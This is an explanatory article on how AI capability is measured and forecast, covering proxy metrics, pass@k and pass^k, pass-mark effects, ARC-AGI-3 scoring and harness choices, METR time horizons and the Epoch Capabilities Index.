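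A model that can't solve a problem may still rank a good next step highly when given the steps before it. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used this idea to get more information from each problem. They gave models an expert's written solution and measured how well the model's predictions matched the expert's choice at every token, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's five most likely ones. They combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving rare words more weight, to get 80 "proxy metrics".

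One test used curves fitted to early versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, to predict its accuracy after about 18 times as much training. It compared the best proxy for each benchmark, chosen using only the early versions, with loss on general text and compute.

| Predictor | Average error over ten benchmarks | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy metric | 2.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Loss on general text | 5.9 points | 13.1 points |
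| Compute | 5.5 points | 12.9 points |

The proxy was the most accurate predictor on only five of the ten benchmarks. Its average was better mainly because it avoided very large errors. Forecasting a score also requires estimating the proxy's future value. Patel and colleagues extrapolated that value separately, over about a fourfold increase in compute. Their average error was 3% of the range the proxy covered during training.

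They also ranked 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks, including olympiad programming and graduate-level science. Ranking the models by loss on general text had a correlation of only 0.36 with their real ranking. The best single proxy, chosen using other benchmarks, reached 0.54, and a learned combination reached 0.81. The combination requires real scores from some models on some benchmarks before anyone can apply it to a new benchmark. It also ranks only existing models, which is easier than predicting how well a future model will do.

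### Reasoning, later training and closed models

Many current models write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. The probability of the correct answer is then a sum over every passage the model might write:

P(correct) = sum over all passages r of P(r) × P(correct | r)

There are too many possible passages to calculate this sum. A tester can estimate it by letting the model reason many times and counting how often it reaches the correct answer, but this estimate is just the ordinary success rate. The probability of the answer immediately after the question is easy to measure, but it shows how well the model does without reasoning. Measuring the probability the model gives to an expert's solution also avoids the sum, but may underrate a model that solves problems in its own way.

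Another problem is that training after the initial stage can raise a model's success rate without making it better at predicting text. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI could mostly ignore this in 2023 because GPT-4 scored about the same on multiple-choice exams before and after reinforcement learning from people's ratings of its answers. Krajewski and colleagues warn that later training can change accuracy in ways their formulas do not cover. DeepMind adds that some later improvements need little compute, and that outsiders may find new ways to get better results from a model already in public use. A forecast based on the original training compute would miss both.

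Some evidence suggests that forecasting can continue into this later stage. Patel and colleagues followed the reasoning version of OLMo-3-7B through its later training and extrapolated their proxies to nearly twice the training compute, with an average error of about 4% of the proxies' range. They did not test agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. Snell and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on examples will also work less well for agents, since agents' tasks combine many skills.

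Outside researchers also can't see the probabilities of some commercial models. They can still use such a model as the expert in Patel and colleagues' method, which needs only the expert's text, but they can't measure how well it predicts someone else's solution. They can only sample its answers, which tells them little until some are correct. Companies may also withhold the information needed to forecast directly from compute. OpenAI published its forecast for GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size or training compute, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation or extend it to the next model.

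## How do repeated attempts, pass marks and efficiency penalties reshape a trend?

A model that finds a proof in 2% of its attempts is useful to a mathematician who can run it a hundred times and check every result by computer. But a model that makes bank transfers is not safe to leave unsupervised if it gets only 98% of them right. Testers have a different metric for each situation, and the two metrics can show the same progress happening at very different times.

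### One success or all successes

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at an item succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

| Success rate on one attempt | pass@100 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0% |
| 1% | 63% | 0% |
| 2% | 87% | 0% |
| 10% | 100% | 0% |
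| 50% | 100% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 100% | 43% |
| 99% | 100% | 92% |

Suppose the rows are seven successive models. On a graph of pass@100, the task goes from nearly impossible to solved over the first four models, and then nothing happens. On a graph of pass^8, nothing happens for five models, and then the score shoots up. (The formula for pass^k is the exact-match formula with attempts in place of tokens, and it also describes a long task in which every step must succeed.)

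Pass@k suits work where success is easy to recognise, such as proofs that a computer can check or programs that come with tests. It also suits the study of attackers, who may need to succeed only once. Without a reliable check it is misleading, because a hundred attempts with a 2% success rate give the user about two right answers and 98 wrong ones. Pass^k suits systems that act without supervision. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service, where GPT-4o succeeded on all eight attempts for fewer than 25% of the retail tasks.

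To estimate pass@k for an item, a tester makes n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c. The obvious next step is to put c/n into the formula in place of p, but the result is too low on average, because the formula curves and errors in c/n therefore don't cancel out. Chen, Tworek and colleagues, who introduced HumanEval in 2021, used an estimate without this bias:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

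C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. With 2 successes in 10 attempts and k at 5, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only failures, so the estimate is 78%. Putting 20% into the simple formula gives 67%.

For c successes in n attempts, the corresponding unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k). The simple formula, (c/n)^k, is too high on average. After 9 successes in 10 attempts, it gives 43% for pass^8, while the unbiased estimate is 20%.

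### Easy and hard items together

For any one item, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over a whole benchmark can shrink much more slowly. If the items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share still unsolved after k attempts is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1 / (k + 1)

| Attempts per item | Unsolved, every item at 50% | Unsolved, rates spread evenly |
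|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 99 | 0% | 1% |
| 999 | 0% | 0.1% |

The right-hand column is close to a power law because the first few attempts solve the easy items and leave those on which further attempts help least. If the share of items with a success rate below x is proportional to x^b when x is small, the unsolved share after k attempts falls roughly as k^−b. If b is 0.5, cutting the unsolved share to a tenth takes a hundred times as many attempts.

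Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this on real tasks in *Large Language Monkeys*. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks, one model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of success on every problem, 20 attempts would have solved about 97% of them. On several benchmarks, they found that a power law described well how the share of problems solved rose with the number of attempts.

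In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed that failures on single problems fall exponentially as attempts increase. They showed that a small fraction of problems with tiny success rates is enough to make failures across all problems follow a power law instead. (Strictly, the power law is in the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost the same as the unsolved share once that share is small.) The power law breaks down in some cases because these very hard problems are missing. They also found that forecasting from an estimated distribution of success rates took between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the computation needed for an equally accurate forecast from fitting the curve directly.

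So the exponent depends on the benchmark's mix of items as much as on the model. Adding fifty very hard problems would flatten the same model's curve. On a finite test, the power law must also end eventually. Once only one unsolved item remains, the failure rate falls exponentially again, or stops falling if the model can never solve that item.

For the same average score, pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all k attempts, is higher when questions vary in difficulty. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, pass^8 is 1/9, or 11%, compared with 0.4% if every question has a 50% success rate. A published pass^k is therefore consistent with a range of single-attempt scores. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet-analysis benchmark correctly on all five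 attempts. Its average score on one attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always gets the same questions right and the rest wrong, to 91%, if it has the same chance on every question.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure this kind of reliability. Its 544 prompts are easy for people and come in groups of four related versions. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When those five had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and related versions, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

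Much of that drop comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. The drop still matters to a customer who needs four right answers in a row, but it is not evidence of a separate defect that single tries miss.

The choice of metric matters more for ranking the models. Twelve representative systems were nearly tied on succeeding at least once in four tries, with scores from 98.5% to 100%, but their scores for succeeding every time ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

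Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries and reviewers found such a failure absurd. The 86% is therefore a score on known kinds of weak spot, not a success rate on easy tasks in general. Because the prompts were selected partly using those five models' failures, comparing them with later models on this exam will tend to exaggerate progress. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text.

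### Where to draw the line

Graders of essays, legal memos or designs often award points under a rubric, then pass any work that reaches a fixed mark. Suppose a developer releases a model every three months, and each model's work scores 5 points higher on average than the previous model's. Scores for individual pieces follow a bell curve around that average, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

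| Release | Average points | Pass mark 70 | Pass mark 80 | Pass mark 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 65 | 16% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 | 70 | 50% | 2% | 0% |
| 4 | 75 | 84% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 80 | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| 6 | 85 | 99.9% | 84% | 16% |
| 7 | 90 | 100% | 98% | 50% |

Every column contains the same jump, and raising the pass mark by 10 points delays it by six months. As with multiple-choice items, more variation makes the rise more gradual. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the pass rate at a mark of 70 would climb from 31% to 84% over the seven releases.

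Ratios between pass rates are especially easy to misread. At a pass mark of 80, the fourth release passes seven times as often as the third, though its work is only 5 points better. OpenAI said, according to IBTimes UK, that GPT-6.2 Astra passed a benchmark of legal work at more than twice the rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That ratio could reflect a large difference in quality or a small one between scores near the pass mark.

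Some cutoffs have a good reason behind them. That legal benchmark gives zero to a memo with a material error, such as an invented citation, and many law firms would agree. Other cutoffs are conventions. *VeriMath* (2026), a study of AI-written maths exam questions, passes a question only if experts find it correct and on the syllabus and rate it at least 4 out of 5 for both difficulty level and clarity. Correctness and fit with the syllabus were high, but far fewer questions passed because of the level and clarity requirements. Lowering the required rating from 4 to 3 would raise the pass rate without any change in the questions.

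### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The best models scored under 1% in March, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November. Scores have risen that fast on few other benchmarks, and several features of the scoring and test setup contributed to the jump.

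The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number a person takes. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes. If h is the human number for a level and a is the model's, then

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

| Model's actions where a person needs 10 | Level score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 15 | 44% |
| 20 | 25% |
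| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, explains that without squaring, a model that took twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit, and the score would not separate near-human play from wasteful play well enough. The last row is the standard example in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*. That case can't occur on the official test, because the foundation stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The lowest score for a completed level is therefore 4%.

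Each level in a game is weighted by its number, so level 1 has a weight of 1 and level 2 a weight of 2. The game score is the weighted average of the level scores, with zero for levels the model didn't complete. It can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The benchmark score is the average of the game scores. *OPINE-World* (2026) applied these rules to the public scorecards of two models and reproduced their published totals.

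Here is how completion and efficiency combine in a game with six levels:

| Levels completed | Actions compared with a person | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 | Twice as many | 7% |
| First 3 | The same | 29% |
| All 6 | Twice as many | 25% |
| All 6 | The same | 100% |

Halving the number of actions multiplies the score by 4, and finishing the game multiplies it by 3.5, so a model that does both scores 14 times as high.

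The foundation changed the rule in April 2026. At launch, h was the number of actions taken by the second-best of about ten first-time players, and no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky early choice could make that baseline nearly unbeatable, and that a player who beat it easily on every level but one still fell short of 100%. Now h is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, and the cap is higher, so a very good score on one level can make up for a weaker score on another. If the second-best person took 10 actions and the median person 15, a model that took 20 now gets 56% instead of 25%.

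ARC Prize estimated the rule change's overall effect at about half a point. That is small on a 100-point scale, but every model scored less than half a point at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the March scores as 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.26% for GPT-5.4 and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. The April version of the technical paper lists 0.40%, 0.20% and 0.50% for the same models, which moves Opus from third place to first. The rule change can't explain all of these differences, because it could only raise scores and GPT-5.4's fell.

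### What did a score below 1% contain?

Replays show that early models could sometimes finish a first level and then got stuck. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.7 completed level 1 of the game ka59 in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did. Level 2 required the correct rule for clicks, so the model got stuck there and scored 2.04% for the game. It also completed level 1 of another game, ar25, where it scored 0.15%, and it scored zero on at least two others.

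The model completed exactly one level in each game, but under the formula it scored 2.04% on ka59 and 0.15% on ar25, a factor of 14 apart. The weights of ka59's seven levels add up to 28, so the first level is worth at most 3.6% of the game, and a score of 2.04% implies a human baseline of about 28 actions. On ar25, which has eight levels, a score of 0.15% implies that the model took more than four times as many actions as a person.

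An overall score is therefore a poor measure of how many levels a weak model finished. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the foundation's 55 semi-private test games. If each game has seven levels, the model could have got this score by completing the first level of about seven games with as many actions as a person, or the first level of all 55 with three times as many.

In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July 2026 commentary, Alberto wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% made it 20 times better than GPT-5.5. That is roughly the ratio of their scores, but in a seven-level game, a model's score rises 27-fold when it goes from completing one level with three times the human number of actions to completing two levels at human pace.

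The scoring rules still don't account for most of the later rise, because later models finished far more of the games. Every completed level earns at least 4% of its weight, so GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, completed levels carrying at most 11% of the total weight. Better efficiency alone could not have lifted its score above that 11%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup in September. Since a game score can't exceed the weight of the completed levels, Astra must have completed levels carrying at least 62.7% of the total weight.

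ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes efficiency as closer to all-or-nothing: once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected efficiency to remain a weakness even once models could finish games. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average.

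### The same model in two setups

A model needs software, often called a harness, to pass it each picture of the game and carry out its moves. The foundation's standard setup is deliberately plain and the same for every company. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that this setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time from only its past moves and brief notes. When the history grew too long, the setup also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting history. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

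The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two scores aren't comparable because Opus 5 was tested on the harder semi-private games, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the standard setup.

Chollet replied that setups built for the benchmark are off limits, but that general settings open to every customer are fair. Chollet granted that different settings for different companies create a problem of parity and accepted this as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes results for both kinds of setup. These are the best scores on the semi-private games, from *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) and ARC Prize's *Results*:

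| Model | Month (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Scores in the standard column rise quickly but in steps. The sudden jump appears when someone compares a score in one column with a score in the other. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% and described the benchmark as saturated. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, many reports, including TNW's own, then compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. ARC Prize makes the same mistake easy by listing a single ARC-AGI-3 score per model, taken from the standard setup in July and from adapted setups in the autumn.

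At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 98.6% on the adapted one, so changing the setup raised the score by about 36 points. The effort setting also mattered much less on the adapted setup, where the score never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning effort set to none. On the standard setup, it ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. At most effort settings, the adapted run also cost less than half as much as the standard one.

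Even the standard setup for ARC-AGI-3 has changed. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a copy of posts by ARC Prize, links to a new default prompt with an explicit invitation for the model to carry notes forward. Scores from before and after such a change are not strictly comparable.

With more elaborate setups, the rise appeared even earlier. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) let models write programs that simulated each game. GPT-5.4, which had scored about 0.2% on the official test, completed 8 of the 25 public games and scored 41%, while GPT-5.5 completed 15 and scored 58%. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested four agent designs with the same two models. Average scores rose from 34% for GPT-5.4 at high effort to 73% for GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, and the number of unfinished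 levels fell. These tests showed solid progress in spring 2026 from a respectable starting point, even though both models did very poorly on the official test.

These results are also the least trustworthy evidence of general ability, because the public games are easier and anyone who designs a setup can study them first. The foundation gives the example of a setup that researchers built around three public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, tr87, but left it at 0% on bp35. This suggests that such setups carry over to some games and not to others, although the technical paper concludes that they don't carry over to unseen games.

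### What does 100% stand for?

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. It is not an average score. Players solved the whole game in 145 (42%) of the 342 recorded plays of the public games. All ten players solved the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

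momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose the measure to get the result. In this view the score is close to a yes-or-no test of matching good human play, the squared penalty has no justification, and refusing a better setup is like forbidding step-by-step reasoning on the earlier ARC tests. The point about the headline is fair, since it compares what some people can do with what a model does on average. The gap in March was enormous all the same: 0.4% is a long way below 48%, even allowing for the harder games. The yes-or-no description goes too far, because a model that takes twice as many actions as a person still gets a quarter of the credit.

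A model that completes every level at the human baseline gets 100%, and so does one that needs half as many actions. GPT-6 Astra was already near the top of the scale in September, so the score could show almost none of what GPT-6.2 Astra does better on the adapted setup. ARC Prize does not call GPT-6 Astra a general intelligence based on its result. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation is looking for ways to test open-ended invention instead.

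## Is progress speeding up, or does the measurement scale make it look so?

Once models reach a benchmark's ceiling, researchers have to replace it, and scores on the new one start near zero again. In 2025 METR, a research nonprofit, proposed a measure called the time horizon that could track models from GPT-2 onwards on a single scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, and faster since 2024. On other scales, much the same progress looks close to a straight line.

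### From stopwatch to horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, take a person about a second, and the longest take about 30 hours.

The researchers first timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, as they attempted the tasks, and offered them bonuses for finishing quickly. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks without usable times, the researchers estimated the length.

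Then they ran each model about eight times on each task and marked every run as a success or a failure. On tasks with a continuous score, the pass mark was roughly human performance, so partial progress on the hardest tasks usually counted as zero.

Finally, they fitted an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are fitted for each model. When t equals h the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. These are the curves for two imaginary models that both have a 50% horizon of one hour:

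| Task length | Success rate, β = 1 | Success rate, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% | 99.6% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 0.4% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve for a model's success rate passes through 80%. It is 15 minutes for the first model and 30 minutes for the second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, so it resembled the first model.

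A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. METR (2026) says it is commonly misread as how long an AI can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

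The measured time horizon also depends on who is timed and on which tasks. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on fixes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed only 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026.

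### How the doubling time shrank

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The line gave a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon doubled at the same pace.

In January 2026, METR released version 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170 and 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. The doubling time now depended heavily on where the line began:

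| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(Version 1.1 has no results for the earliest models, so its first row borrows their original estimates.)

Comparing the rows suggests that progress sped up. The second and third columns cover mostly the same models, and the difference between them comes from a change in the test, which alone shortened the doubling time by a fifth. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

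The forum post *METR Time Horizons* concluded from the update that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is again about tenfold a year. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

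The 3.6-month figure can't safely be compared with the original seven months or with the 89 days in the table, because the tasks and starting dates differ. The first comparison would suggest that progress has become roughly twice as fast, and the second that it has slowed slightly.

### Twelve hours, or somewhere between 5 and 66

After a correction in March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The ends differ by a factor of 13, or 3.7 doublings, which is equivalent to 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days.

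The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Estimating where the curve crosses 50% requires long tasks that the model mostly fails, and few of those were left. METR calculates its intervals by drawing tasks and attempts at random from the data, refitting the curve, and repeating this thousands of times. When a draw leaves out several of the remaining failures, the curve falls slowly and reaches 50% at a length beyond any task in the suite. The lower end of the interval is closer to the estimate because the suite has many more short tasks.

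Measurements of earlier models also relied on little data. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of 2025's progress took place between horizons of one and four hours, where the original suite had just 14 tasks. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1.

Choices in the analysis matter more where data are thin. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the version 1.1 tasks. The 27-hour estimate came from a new set of tasks, so it can't be compared directly with Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

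### Why small gains in reliability lengthen the horizon

Part of the growth may be simple arithmetic. Suppose a task consists of n steps, each of which succeeds with probability s, and one failure ruins the whole. The chance of finishing is s^n, the same formula as for exact match. Setting it to one half gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln s

| Success per step | 50% length | 80% length |
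|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but makes the horizon ten times as long. If each step takes a person a minute, the horizon goes from just over an hour to eleven and a half hours. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon. A model that improves from 99% to 99.5%, 99.75% and 99.875% therefore seems to be slowing down on a plot of its success rate per step, because each gain is half the last, even though its horizon doubles every time.

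The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that the model never recovers from an error. METR's data allow a rough check on the first assumption. If steps were independent and equally hard, the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon. It was about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Kwa and colleagues found that it is typically about 20%. Real success rates fall more gradually with task length than the formula predicts. At four times the 50% horizon, independent steps would give a success rate of 6%, while a logistic curve with β = 1 gives 20%. As with exact-match scores, variation in difficulty probably explains much of the difference.

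The second assumption is further from the truth. Kwa and colleagues sorted samples of failed runs by cause. An early GPT-4 model had repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of 31 failures, while o1, a later OpenAI model, had done so in 2 of 32. Learning to recover from errors has the same effect on the formula as making fewer of them. If a model makes errors on 1% of steps but notices and fixes 90% of them, only 0.1% of steps are fatal, and its 50% length rises from 69 steps to 693.

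### An index without units

Time horizons need a human time for every task. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, does without them. It is a capability index, a single number per model that Epoch fits to scores on many benchmarks, using the formula

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. If α is 1, a model scores 27% when its capability is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, 73% when its capability is one unit above, and 88% when it is two units above.

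This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 88% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0, which puts its capability at 2. It also scores 27% on a hard benchmark, whose difficulty must then be 3. Model B has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 73%, so its capability is 4. Epoch does this for about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, choosing the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so GPT-5 could score 2.7 in an early version of the index and 150 in the current one.

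Epoch's formula becomes METR's if D is the logarithm of a task's length and C is the logarithm of the horizon. The graphs look different because Epoch plots C, while METR's graph on a linear axis shows the exponential of C.

### One set of results, two pictures

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues from this that neither graph can tell us how fast AI is really improving. Lewis found that METR's horizons are close to an exponential function of the raw score, the share of tasks a model completes. Each additional 6 points or so doubles the horizon. Here are five imaginary models released at equal intervals:

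| Model | Raw score | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 1 hour |
| 2 | 52% | 2 hours |
| 3 | 58% | 4 hours |
| 4 | 64% | 8 hours |
| 5 | 70% | 16 hours |

A graph of the middle column is a straight line, and a graph of the right-hand column is an explosion.

The design of the suite explains the 6 points. Its original tasks range from about one second to 30 hours, which is nearly 17 doublings. If the tasks are spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling contains about 6% of them, so a model that doubles its horizon solves about another 6%.

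Choosing between the pictures requires an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal amounts of the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale for temperature, so going from 10° to 20° is the same increase as going from 20° to 30°. Hours are an interval scale for time, but each extra hour of time horizon need not represent the same increase in ability.

Lewis shows what follows if ability is treated as proportional to the time horizon. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 719, so the step between them would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. This example is shaky because Opus 4.6's estimate has a wide interval, and on the 80% horizon the step was only 40% as large as everything before it. But any exponential trend eventually produces such results. By the same measure, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about 30 times the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

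Lewis suspects that time horizons grow exponentially because of how long people take on harder tasks, rather than because of AI. People's times on the same task differ more by multiples than by fixed amounts, and the time someone needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A child may need minutes for a multiplication that an adult knows by heart, and the adult may need weeks for an exam question that takes a doctoral student an hour. If working time rises exponentially with difficulty, a model whose ability rises steadily will have a time horizon that grows exponentially.

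One good reply, which Lewis partly accepts, is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can take over tasks twice as long may well be worth about twice as much, regardless of how its "ability" has changed. Hours may be the right unit for estimating how much work AI could take over, but the data do not support using them to measure how clever the model is.

The data don't establish that the Epoch index is an interval scale either. On the S-curve, going from 50% to 73% counts as the same gain as going from 73% to 88%, although the first is 23 percentage points and the second is 15. Lewis notes that a straight line cut off at both ends fitted the scores just as well when Epoch used it in place of the S-curve. Changing the curve moves models closer together or further apart without altering their order much, so it affects individual gaps more than the overall trend.

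### What happened in 2024?

Agreement between several scales might still mean something, even if each one is open to doubt. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four: its own index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a machine-learning test in which models get five attempts to submit working code. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. They fitted the curves to early models only, checked them against later ones, then moved the cutoff forward and repeated the test.

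On the first three measures, progress since 2023 was faster than a straight line predicts. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for models that reason at length before they answer, which first appeared in 2024. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also fit well, so the test did not establish a growth rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration.

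Epoch judged the curves by their predictions, so a more flexible curve could not win just by fitting old data more closely. Epoch also ran versions of the test that corrected for how often companies release models. But the test takes each measurement scale as given, so it shows only that the numbers bent upwards on those scales. The bend could come from the choice of scale rather than from faster progress.

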